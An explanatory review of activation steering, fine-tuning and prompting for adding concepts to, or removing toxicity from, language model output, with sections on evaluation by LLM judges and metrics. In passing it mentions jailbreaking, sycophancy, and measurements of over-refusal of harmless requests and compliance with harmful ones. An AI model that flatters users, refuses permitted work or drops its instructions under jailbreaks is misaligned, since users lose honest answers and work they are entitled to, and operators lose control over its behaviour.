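# Activation steering, fine-tuning and prompting compared for adding and removing concepts in language model output

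## What adding or removing a concept means, and how prompting and fine-tuning do it

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. People who deploy these models often want to add something to the output that the user did not ask for, such as a subject, a language or a tone, or to keep out something that the user's input would otherwise elicit, such as abuse. Three methods are common. Prompting adds an instruction to the model's input. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on examples of the wanted output. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes internally while it generates text, and leaves the input and the trained model unchanged.

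Steering is the newest of the three methods, and its early advocates hoped it would replace prompting and fine-tuning for many uses. In experiments so far, whether it can seems to depend a good deal on whether the goal is to add a concept to the output or keep one out.

### Injection and removal

A concept here is anything a text can express, whether a topic, an object, a style or a property. Carrots, French and toxicity all count. Concept injection means making a model's output express a concept that the user's request does not ask for. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering using a hundred short, deliberately bland requests, such as "Tell a story." Injecting the concept "carrot" works if the model tells a story with carrots in it. It fails if the model just repeats the word "carrot"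 instead of telling a story, or tells a story without carrots.

Concept removal means stopping a model's output from expressing a concept that it otherwise would. For example, given the first half of a sentence that insults a group of people, a model built to continue text plausibly will tend to continue the insult, as such sentences usually do. Removal succeeds if the continuation contains no toxicity. Toxicity is a common test case for removal, and the only one that Macocco and colleagues tried.

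The input plays a different part in adding a concept than in removing one. "Tell a story" is neutral about carrots, so an injection method has to introduce them without help from the input. The hostile half-sentence already makes an insult more likely, so a removal method has to work against the input. Adding carrots also leaves fewer acceptable outputs, because only a small share of possible stories involve them, whereas almost any civil continuation of the half-sentence will do.

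### Tokens, activations and weights

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so each token has a running vector that every layer updates. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

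A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes an input. Their length is fixed for a given model, at 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. Their values change with every input. The weights are the numbers inside the layers, mostly arranged as large matrices, that turn one set of activations into the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types.

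A base model is trained only to continue text. Given "Tell a story.", it may well tell one, but it may also list more writing exercises, which would also be a valid continuation. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions in a chat. Its input has a fixed layout with separate places for a system message (standing directions from whoever runs the service), the user's request and the model's reply.

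### Prompting

To add the concept of carrots by prompting, we put a sentence about carrots before the request. Adding this sentence $s$ to the request $x$ changes the distribution from which the model draws its output $y$ from $P(y \mid x)$ to $P(y \mid s, x)$, but doesn't change the model's weights.

The simplest way to get $s$ is to fill in a fixed template. Macocco and colleagues wrote ten, including "You are an expert of X" and "Your core topic of conversation is X", where X is the concept. They drew one at random for each output so that their results would not depend on a single wording. The sentence goes directly before the request for base models and into the system message for instruction-tuned models, where it replaces the usual line about being a helpful assistant.

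Another way is to have a second language model write the instruction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this for every concept in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They asked the second model for a prompt that would direct the target model to include content related to the concept, even where the content does not answer the question or seems out of context, and they allowed it to add worked examples. For the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", the instruction was a full paragraph long and suggested, for instance, that an answer about the weather might mention how a sunny day brings joy. When Wu and colleagues placed it before a request to explain natural selection, the model compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture and then discussed birds' beaks.

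Both of these are called prompting, but they are rather different interventions. "You are an expert of carrots" gives the model a speciality, from which it has to infer that carrots belong in the story. The *AXBENCH* instruction tells the model to include the concept in its answer even if it doesn't fit. The explicit instruction would probably add the concept more reliably, so interpreting a weak result for "prompting" requires knowing which kind the experimenters used.

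To remove a concept, the instruction describes what the model should avoid or what it should be instead. Macocco and colleagues took ten such prompts from earlier work on toxicity. Some are plain prohibitions, such as a request to complete the text without saying anything harmful. Others describe a character, such as a request for the continuation that a peaceful and wise person like Gandhi might give.

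An instruction at the start of the input can still affect the hundredth word of the output because attention carries its influence forward. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes the effect of added tokens as spreading up through the layers and across to later positions. Prompting therefore changes activations too, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats it as a form of activation steering and copies its effect with simpler interventions. The methods differ in where a person intervenes. A prompt writer controls activations only indirectly, by choosing words.

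That indirectness is also the main criticism of prompting. In *From Weights to Activations*, a survey of ways to adapt models, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note that results change with the wording of an instruction and the order of any examples, and that a model's input limit restricts how much a prompt can contain. Users can also get a model to ignore its instructions, a practice known as jailbreaking.

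### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the input no longer has to mention the concept. Afterwards, the user types only "Tell a story." and the model still writes about carrots.

The first step is to generate examples of the concept. Macocco and colleagues had Mistral-7B-instruct write 400 sentences for each concept, some stating facts (carrots are low in calories and high in fibre) and some telling a one-sentence story (a carrot completes an old recipe and reunites a family). When they trained instruction-tuned models, they presented every sentence as the reply to the same request, "Tell me something." Wu and colleagues made examples that were closer to the final task. They had GPT-4o mini answer varied real instructions and work the concept into each answer, which gave 72 examples per concept.

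Training then adjusts the weights so that the example texts become more probable. For a request $x$ and an example response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term in the loss depends on the probability that the model gave one token of the example, with the request and the earlier tokens as context. If the next token in the example is "carrot" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it adds about 0.7. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times over the whole set of examples.

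Choosing the step size (the "learning rate") takes some trial and error. In a test on the carrot sentences, Macocco and colleagues found that a rate of $10^{-5}$ left the loss too high, although carrots already appeared fairly often in the output. At $10^{-3}$, the loss often dropped too fast and fluctuated, so they settled on $10^{-4}$.

The fine-tuning loss counts every token in the examples equally, not just those that express the concept, so the model learns the examples' style along with their subject. One of the models that Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned on sentences about carrots was asked to tell a myth and began, "A long, dark night saw a lone carrot thrive". The ornate style comes from the training sentences, so someone who wanted the model to mention carrots in plain prose would need to train it on plain examples.

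### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new task produces another model as large as the original. For GPT-3, that means storing another 175 billion weights per task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which requires less storage and has since become very popular.

Consider one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. It turns an input vector $x$ (here a vector of activations, no longer the user's request) into $Wx$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and trains a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

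$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. In practice, $BA$ is multiplied by a constant, $\alpha/r$, so the user doesn't have to retune other settings when the rank changes. After training, the scaled $BA$ can be added to $W$, and the adapted model then runs at the same speed as the original.

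LoRA's two thin matrices hold $r(d + k)$ numbers in total. A full-width square matrix in GPT-3 has $d = k = 12{,}288$, so full fine-tuning trains $12{,}288^2$, or about 151 million, numbers in that matrix alone. LoRA at rank 2 trains $2 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288) = 49{,}152$, which is smaller by a factor of 3,072. For a matrix of width 4,096, the example size in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), LoRA at rank 2 trains 16,384 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million.

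A correction this small can evidently be enough. Macocco and colleagues used rank 2 on the attention parts of their models and saw no improvement at rank 4 or 8. Writing out the product shows what such a correction can do. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the columns of $B$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the rows of $A$, then

$$BAx = (a_1 \cdot x)\, b_1 + (a_2 \cdot x)\, b_2$$

The LoRA correction adds two fixed directions to the output of the matrix, each by an amount that depends on the input and so can vary from token to token. Simple activation steering is mathematically similar, but it adds one fixed direction, by an amount that a person sets. With LoRA, training also chooses the directions in many matrices at once.

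### Why removal needs different training data

When fine-tuning to inject a concept, the request used in the training examples can matter very little. All 400 carrot sentences were paired with the request "Tell me something.", and the models still mentioned carrots when asked for a myth or a description. This is plausibly because carrots are about equally unlikely after any of these requests, so a change in the weights that makes them likely after one also makes them more likely after the others.

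The same method fails to remove toxicity. Suppose a hostile-sounding model is trained on several hundred polite sentences. The loss depends on the probability of each sentence given the text before it, and that text is usually polite too. The model would already continue such text politely, so its loss starts low and training has little to correct. The examples also contain no evidence about what should follow an insult. After training, the model may be slightly better at polite conversation but just as likely to complete an insult.

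The training set therefore has to pair the provocation with the wanted response. Macocco and colleagues drew theirs from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings and continuations with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. They kept the cases where the opening scored above 0.875 and the continuation below 0.05, which left 455 pairs for training. After such openings, the untrained model gives toxic continuations a high probability. Training raises the probability of the civil continuation and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers that of the toxic ones. The toxic continuations never appear in the training data, because the ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for text to avoid.

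Steering methods do not need the pairs of provocations and civil replies, because the intervention shifts the activations towards those of clean text whatever the prompt is. For steering, Macocco and colleagues used 356 toxic texts and 379 clean ones, with no link between the two sets. Fine-tuning and steering therefore use different data to learn to remove toxicity, which could explain some of the gap between their results.

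### Activation steering and the hopes for it

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. One first finds a direction in activation space that goes with a concept, for instance by comparing activations on texts with and without it. This direction is called the steering vector. Adding a multiple of it at one or more layers strengthens the concept, while subtracting a multiple or projecting the direction out weakens it. The size of the multiple is the steering strength. When the steering is turned off, the model behaves as it did before. Ostermann and colleagues describe all three methods using a path through a landscape, in which fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way.

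An earlier version of the idea appears in *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021), which induced concepts by setting selected "expert" neurons to the values they typically have when the concept is present. The term "steering vector" and much of the optimism about steering go back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). They suspected that a trained model already contains what it needs to produce a given sentence, so one only has to find the right change to its activations. For each of a large set of English sentences, they searched for a single vector that would make a small GPT-2 output that sentence when added to its activations, with its weights unchanged. They almost always found one, and the outputs scored above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the target. This is strong evidence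 that activations give fine control over output, but weaker evidence for a practical method, because each sentence needed its own search and had to be known in advance.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used much less computation by deriving a vector from just two contrasting prompts, with no training. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's outputs contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. They argued that prompting has "limited reliability" and that fine-tuning has known side effects on a model's overall performance. They also conjectured that a model trained on the writings of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, yet produce eloquent mathematics in response to no prompt, because its training data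 never combined the two. Steering might activate both at once. They offered this as a thought experiment and did not test it.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) applied activation steering to truthfulness, shifting activations during generation along a direction associated with factually correct statements. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, doesn't change the weights and adds little computation when the model runs. Wu and colleagues add that one might be able to interpret a steering vector, which is hard to do with a prompt's effect or with retrained weights.

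Steering's savings in resources are clearest against full fine-tuning and smaller against lighter methods such as LoRA. A year before Subramani and colleagues published, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the stored difference between GPT-3 and an adapted version from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. LoRA still requires running a training job and tuning its settings, which Ostermann and colleagues count as a drawback of even the light forms of fine-tuning. Early papers differed in which methods they compared with steering. Turner and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they wanted to consider only lighter methods. Ostermann and colleagues cite other work from 2023 in which steering changed sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, about as effectively as fine-tuning did. In later comparisons, steering has mostly done worse than prompting. *How Controllable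 Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds prompting better overall, although steering can match or beat it when the behaviour is specified only coarsely.

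## Measuring success: concept, instruction and fluency

A comparison of methods has to check at least whether the concept is present, whether the text answers the request and whether it reads well. When Macocco and colleagues tested steering on the concept "carrot", one steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" twice. This text is useless, but it would pass a test that checked only for carrots. Testing only for good prose isn't enough either, since a model can write well while ignoring the concept.

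There are far too many texts for people to read, so researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' outputs against a written rubric. Wu and colleagues first had their judge, GPT-4o mini, give a single rating for how well a response handled both the request and the concept, but the rating usually didn't reflect a missing concept as long as the response followed the request. They switched to three separate questions, each with its own prompt and a rating of 0, 1 or 2.

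The concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is present but minimal or awkward, and 2 if the text incorporates it fully and naturally. The instruct score (called the instruction score here) runs from unrelated to the request to clearly related. The fluency score runs from incomprehensible or repetitive to almost perfect. Wu and colleagues included fluency because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words that relate to the concept and the request but make no sense.

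The published answers to the request about natural selection, with enjoyable experiences as the concept, show how the ratings work. The prompted answer with the artist and the birds' beaks got 1 for concept, 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency. A steered answer that included the line "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described the species as participants in a well-attended event got 1, 1 and 2. Another steered model produced gibberish with words like "friends", "music" and "good time" scattered through it. The judge gave it 1 for concept and 0 for both instruction and fluency, so all three answers would tie on the concept score alone.

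### The harmonic mean

Wu and colleagues combine the concept score $C$, the instruction score $I$ and the fluency score $F$ into an overall score using the harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0. A response rated (2, 2, 2) scores $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2$, one rated (2, 1, 1) scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$, and one rated (0, 2, 2) scores 0. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to both (2, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), although the first response did what was asked, if clumsily, and the second left out the concept.

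Macocco and colleagues describe this combination as a geometric mean, but the *AXBENCH* paper says it is a harmonic mean. The error makes little difference, since the geometric mean of (2, 1, 1) is 1.26 and the harmonic mean is 1.2, and both are 0 whenever one rating is 0. In their own experiments, Macocco and colleagues report the ratings separately instead of combining them.

The harmonic mean of three ratings of 0, 1 or 2 is 0 if any rating is 0, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A low average therefore means that many responses failed completely on at least one rating, rather than that all of them were slightly poor. For example, if a method averages 0.3, between 70% and 85% of its responses received a zero on at least one rating, because the rest each score between 1 and 2.

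The average doesn't show how an output failed. An unsteered model typically writes fluent, relevant text without the concept, which is rated (0, 2, 2) and scores 0. A model steered so hard that it writes gibberish also scores 0. Anyone choosing a steering strength needs the separate ratings, because the first failure calls for stronger steering and the second for weaker steering.

The overall score also depends on when the averaging is done. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the *AXBENCH* formula to each response and then average the results. If half of a method's responses are rated (0, 2, 2) and half (2, 0, 2), none is good, and the average of their overall scores is 0. Averaging each rating first would give (1, 1, 2) and an overall score of 1.2, which would look respectable.

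### Checking the judge against people

These measurements depend on how accurate the judge's ratings are. Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-32B-IT, an openly available model, as the judge and compared its ratings with their own. They divided 1,200 random texts from the injection experiments among themselves and rated them using the judge's rubric, without knowing which model or method had produced each text. They also rated 200 texts from the removal experiments, on a scale where 2 means no toxicity, 1 means hints of it and 0 means explicit toxicity.

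They measured agreement with a linear kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average distance between the two ratings of the same text. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average distance expected if each rater's 0s, 1s and 2s were shuffled at random among the texts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

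| Rating | Same rating | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept removal | 172 | 28 | 0 | 0.856 |
| Concept injection | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.620 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.456 |

(The published counts for each of the last three rows add up to 1,188, not 1,200.)

Fluency has a lower kappa than injection, even though the judge and the human raters gave the same fluency rating slightly more often. This is because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is higher for fluency. The published figures imply that random ratings would be about 0.96 points apart on injection but only 0.44 apart on fluency, presumably because so many of the texts were fluent.

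By convention, a kappa above 0.6 indicates substantial agreement, and one near 0.8 indicates very good agreement. When the authors rated the same 30 additional texts, their kappa with one another averaged 0.82 across the measures. On injection, the judge therefore agreed with a human rater almost as closely as the human raters agreed with each other, although 30 texts is a small sample and the raters had all worked on the same study.

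The judge and the human raters agreed least on instruction following, and one kind of disagreement explains much of the gap. In 176 cases, the raters gave a 1 and the judge a 2. Most of these texts elaborated on the request instead of carrying it out. Asked to "Explain a belief", for example, a model defined the word "belief" as a deep personal conviction. The judge considered this clearly relevant, while the raters thought the model should have picked a belief and explained it. Counting those 176 cases as agreement raises the share of identical ratings from 69% to 84%, about the same as for injection.

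The rubric that Macocco and colleagues print assigns a 1 to a text that only comments on the instruction or specifies it further. Unless they added that line later, the judge didn't apply it. The *AXBENCH* rubric has no such line and covers only relatedness "in terms of topic". An instruction score of 2 is therefore best read as meaning that the text stays on the subject, which is a much weaker claim than that it does what the user asked.

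### How far other judges can be trusted

Other recent checks give similar results on less evidence. *MetaSteer* (2026) compares GPT-4o mini with one human rater on 50 outputs, half of them from *AXBENCH*, and finds an intraclass correlation (another measure of agreement, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.70. It also raises the concern that steering researchers often use the same model to generate and evaluate texts. In *AXBENCH*, for example, GPT-4o mini wrote the training examples and the steering prompts and then judged the results. If it rates text in its own style more highly, its scores might favour prompting and fine-tuning.

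I doubt this accounts for much of the gap. Yang and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the training data and the prompts, but kept GPT-4o mini as the judge of concept, instruction and fluency. They still found that any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects.

LLM judges are more reliable at scoring a method overall than at judging single texts. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), DeepSeek and GPT-4o gave the main method almost identical scores of +15.25% and +15.42%, but they agreed on only 73% of individual comparisons, excluding ties. They were judging which values a text expressed, which is harder than judging a concrete concept such as carrots. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which isn't about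 steering, compares human ratings of 300 texts with those of a panel of LLM judges. The correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and agreement improved substantially when the ratings were averaged for each model.

Averaging cancels out random errors but not errors that always go in the same direction, such as the lenient treatment of "A belief is a deep, personal conviction". That leniency would distort a comparison if one method produced more of these evasive answers than another.

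Small changes to the judge's prompt also matter. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini did much better when it had to explain itself before giving a score, but Macocco and colleagues found that OLMo2 agreed better with people when it gave the score first. Scoring first also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. There is probably no general rule about which order is better, so anyone who changes the judge should check it against people again.

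### Cheaper measures

Running a 32-billion-parameter judge on hundreds of thousands of texts takes a lot of compute, so Macocco and colleagues looked for simpler measures that would put the methods in the same order. They compared each measure's rankings with the judge's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. The rankings covered 48 averages, one for each combination of eight models and six conditions (no intervention, prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods).

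The measure for injection used Sentence-BERT, a small network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. The score was the cosine of the angle between the vector for the concept's name and the vector for the output. A sentence about London's financial district scored about 0 for "carrot", one about a young rabbit scored 0.22, and a plain statement about the vitamins in carrots scored 0.54. Averaged over many texts, this similarity had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept score.

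For removal, the share of outputs that an existing toxicity classifier labelled harmless had a correlation of 0.96 with the judge's scores. Similarity between the request and the output was a weaker substitute for the instruction score, with a correlation of 0.83, partly because a refusal often restates the request. When asked to "Tell a secret", an unmodified model replied "I don't have secrets to share", which is close to the request in meaning but doesn't fulfil it.

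These correlations are between averages, so they don't show that the simpler measures can reliably grade individual texts. Outputs that the judge rated 2 for concept had a mean similarity of 0.39 (standard deviation 0.15), and those rated 1 had a mean of 0.20 (standard deviation 0.13), so the two groups overlap considerably. The similarity measure also gives high scores to repetitive text. "Carrots are carrot", repeated six times, scored 0.60, higher than the sensible statement about vitamins.

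The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It was the simplest measure and the best easily computed substitute for fluency, with a correlation of 0.81 with the judge's fluency score over the 48 averages. The six repetitions of "Carrots are carrot" contain 18 words but only three different ones, so the ratio is $3/18 \approx 0.17$. A fine-tuned model asked to describe a sound, with "sock" as its concept, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Only "a" is repeated in these 13 words, so the ratio is $12/13 \approx 0.92$.

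### Why perplexity fails

Most steering studies have used perplexity to check fluency. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The sum has the same form as the fine-tuning loss, but here it runs over a finished text, and dividing by $n$ gives the average per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Macocco and colleagues computed perplexity with a separate model, OLMo2-13B, because an intervention may also change the probabilities that the steered model assigns.

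The idea seems reasonable, since garbled text ought to be surprising. Yet in these experiments the correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. Five of their examples show what goes wrong. (The type-token ratios are simple word counts that ignore capitals and punctuation.)

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences on the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
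| A sentence on London's financial district and population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| A storybook sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

Low perplexity can come from plain good prose or from endless repetition, and high perplexity from garbled text or an original turn of phrase. Although lower perplexity is supposed to be better, the only broken text has the lowest value, because once a phrase has occurred a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict. The highest value belongs to a grammatical question. "Carrot" is an unexpected word after "the sound of the", and a text of seven words has little context to prepare for it and few other words to bring down the average. This particularly affects fine-tuned models, because their sentences can be ornate and, in instruction-tuned models, short.

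Researchers outside the steering literature have also criticised perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where a model copies a string of zeros and ones. It proves, for a broad class of language models, that if a model copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with high confidence, there is another string that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. In the experiments, the first string is all zeros and the second is zeros followed by a single one. When the input is long enough, the final digit has little effect on the model, and it writes a zero at the end of both copies.

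Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so one serious mistake in a long text barely changes it. Suppose a model predicts 999 tokens with near certainty but gives the correct thousandth token a probability of only 0.01. That token adds 4.6 to the total negative log-probability. Dividing the total by 1,000 and exponentiating gives a perplexity of about 1.005, where 1 would be perfect.

This result concerns choosing between models by how well they predict a known correct answer, so it doesn't directly address the fluency of generated text. But it does undercut Macocco and colleagues' concession that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models. Veličković and colleagues also cite a more relevant finding from 2019, in which Holtzman and colleagues got better text from a sampling method than from a search for the most probable output, even though the sampled text was less probable.

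### What these measures miss

The type-token ratio works here because the main failure in these experiments was repetition. But a list of random dictionary words would get a perfect score if none occurred twice. The ratio also depends on length. Longer texts have to reuse words like "the" and "of", so a method that produces shorter outputs gets a better ratio even if its text is no more fluent. Macocco and colleagues are unsure whether the ratio would be sensitive enough for future methods that damage text in subtler ways.

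The outputs are generally short. Macocco and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens and Wu and colleagues at 128, both less than a page. Macocco and colleagues found that using 300 tokens made a negligible difference to how the conditions compare, but even outputs of that length can't show whether a model contradicts itself or becomes incoherent after several pages.

The fluency prompt also tells the judge to ignore completeness, relevance, informativeness and coherence with the broader context, and the other prompts have similar exclusions. None of the ratings covers whether the text is true, so a cheerful explanation of natural selection that gets the biology wrong could score (2, 2, 2). The evaluation of removal is even more limited. The judge's safety training often kept it from returning an instruction rating on toxic material, so the evaluation relies mostly on the toxicity score.

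Yang and colleagues used a broader set of eleven measures of side effects. Besides instruction relevance and fluency, these include tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias, exact instruction following, refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. They express each loss as a fraction of the measure's range and average the eleven, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. Some steering methods that beat prompting on the *AXBENCH* overall score lost their advantage once these side effects were counted. Macocco and colleagues object that MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test in this set, measures how well a model recognizes facts and reveals little about changes in how it writes.

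Results can also change with the language of the requests. Yang and colleagues built their interventions with English data, then also tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. One of the simplest steering methods adds the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. It raised the concept score of a small Gemma model by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but it reduced fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages.

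## Building and applying a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from the same routine, which *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages: collecting activations from labelled texts, deriving a direction from them, and injecting that direction while the model generates text. Researchers also have to choose layers, token positions and a steering strength. These choices often differ between studies that use the same name for a method, which matters when comparing their results.

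### Choosing texts and recording activations

The texts with the concept should differ from the texts without it in little besides the concept, because any other consistent difference also ends up in the steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, got close to this with pairs of texts that differ by a single letter. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer A and the other with B. For example, one question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The letter itself also affects the activations, so the wanted answer has to be A in some questions and B in others for that effect to average out.

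A subject like carrots doesn't fit this format well, so researchers usually compare two unpaired sets. Macocco and colleagues compared their 400 carrot sentences with random sentences about their 59 other concepts. The same model wrote both sets, so its style should largely cancel out. Wu and colleagues' sets are less well matched. GPT-4o mini wrote the 72 texts with the concept, but Gemma, the model they wanted to steer, wrote the 72 without it, in answer to a mix of ordinary, coding and mathematical requests. A vector computed from these sets may partly capture the difference between the two models' writing.

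The next step is to run the model on each text and save its activations, which requires no training. A text of 30 tokens yields 30 vectors at every layer, and methods differ in which ones they keep. Panickssery and colleagues keep the vector at the answer letter, and Wu and colleagues keep the vectors at all tokens. Macocco and colleagues keep the vector at the last token when they apply the Panickssery method, but their texts end like ordinary sentences, not with an answer letter. The vector at the last token of a sentence about carrots probably contains less information about the concept than the vector at a letter that answers a question.

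### Directions from averages

The simplest direction is the difference in means (DiffMean). If $H^+$ is the set of activations from texts with the concept and $H^-$ the set from texts without it, then

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Wu and colleagues divide $w$ by its length to get a unit vector $v$, then steer by replacing each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. DiffMean requires both sets of texts but no optimisation.

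Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages the differences within pairs. For a set $D$ of questions $p$ with a positive answer $c^+$ and a negative answer $c^-$, and with $a_L$ for the activation at layer $L$ on the answer letter,

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \left[a_L(p, c^+) - a_L(p, c^-)\right]$$

Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so CAA is DiffMean applied to well-matched texts at a single token. Turner and colleagues had earlier used one pair of prompts, while Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds, which makes the vector less dependent on the incidental features of any one pair.

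Wu and colleagues also tested two directions found with principal component analysis, which identifies the direction along which data vary most. One comes from analyzing the activations with the concept. The other comes from linear artificial tomography, which applies the same analysis to differences between randomly paired activations. Both rely on the concept being the largest source of variation, which may well not be true.

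### A classifier's direction

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI) trains classifiers instead. The attention operation in each layer consists of many heads, which work in parallel and each contribute their own vector. For every head, ITI trains a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. If $a$ is the head's output at the last token of an answer, the classifier gives the probability that the answer is true as

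$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot a}}$$

Training finds the vector $\theta$ that best separates the two sets. The data were 5,918 question-and-answer pairs made from the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. As few as 40 examples are enough to find usable heads and directions.

Many heads turned out to be no better than chance. The best head in LLaMA-7B classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. ITI keeps only the $K$ most accurate heads and shifts their outputs during generation:

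$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ has unit length and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along $\theta$, so $\alpha$ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The same $\alpha$ therefore produces a larger shift in heads whose activations vary more along $\theta$.

ITI can refer to two versions of the method. For each head, Macocco and colleagues use the classifier's direction, while Wang and colleagues use the difference in means, which the original experiments also tried.

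### Linear AcT

DiffMean, CAA and ITI all move every activation by the same amount. This corrects the average but leaves the spread unchanged, and activations on texts with and without a concept often have different spreads. Linear AcT, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced, corrects both. (Four of its developers, including Rodríguez and Blaas, later worked on the comparison by Macocco and colleagues.)

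Linear AcT treats each number in the activation vector separately. It takes the values $a$ of that number on the source texts (without the concept, if the aim is to add it) and the values $b$ on the target texts, sorts both lists, and finds the straight line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ that best maps the first list onto the second:

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - m_a)(b_i - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_i - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega\, m_a$$

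where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the averages. (The published formula has the $b$ values in the denominator, but minimising the squared error that the paper states gives this version.) Suppose the source values are 0, 1 and 2 and the target values are 4, 6 and 8. Then $\omega = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, and the line maps the source values exactly onto the targets. Adding the difference in averages, which is 5, would give 5, 6 and 7.

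The method needs equal numbers of source and target texts, but they don't have to be paired because of the sorting. Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 of each per concept and averaged the activations over the tokens of each text. They fit the layers in order, running the model with the earlier layers' changes in place before fitting each new one. Otherwise the change at a later layer would correct for a difference that an earlier change had already removed.

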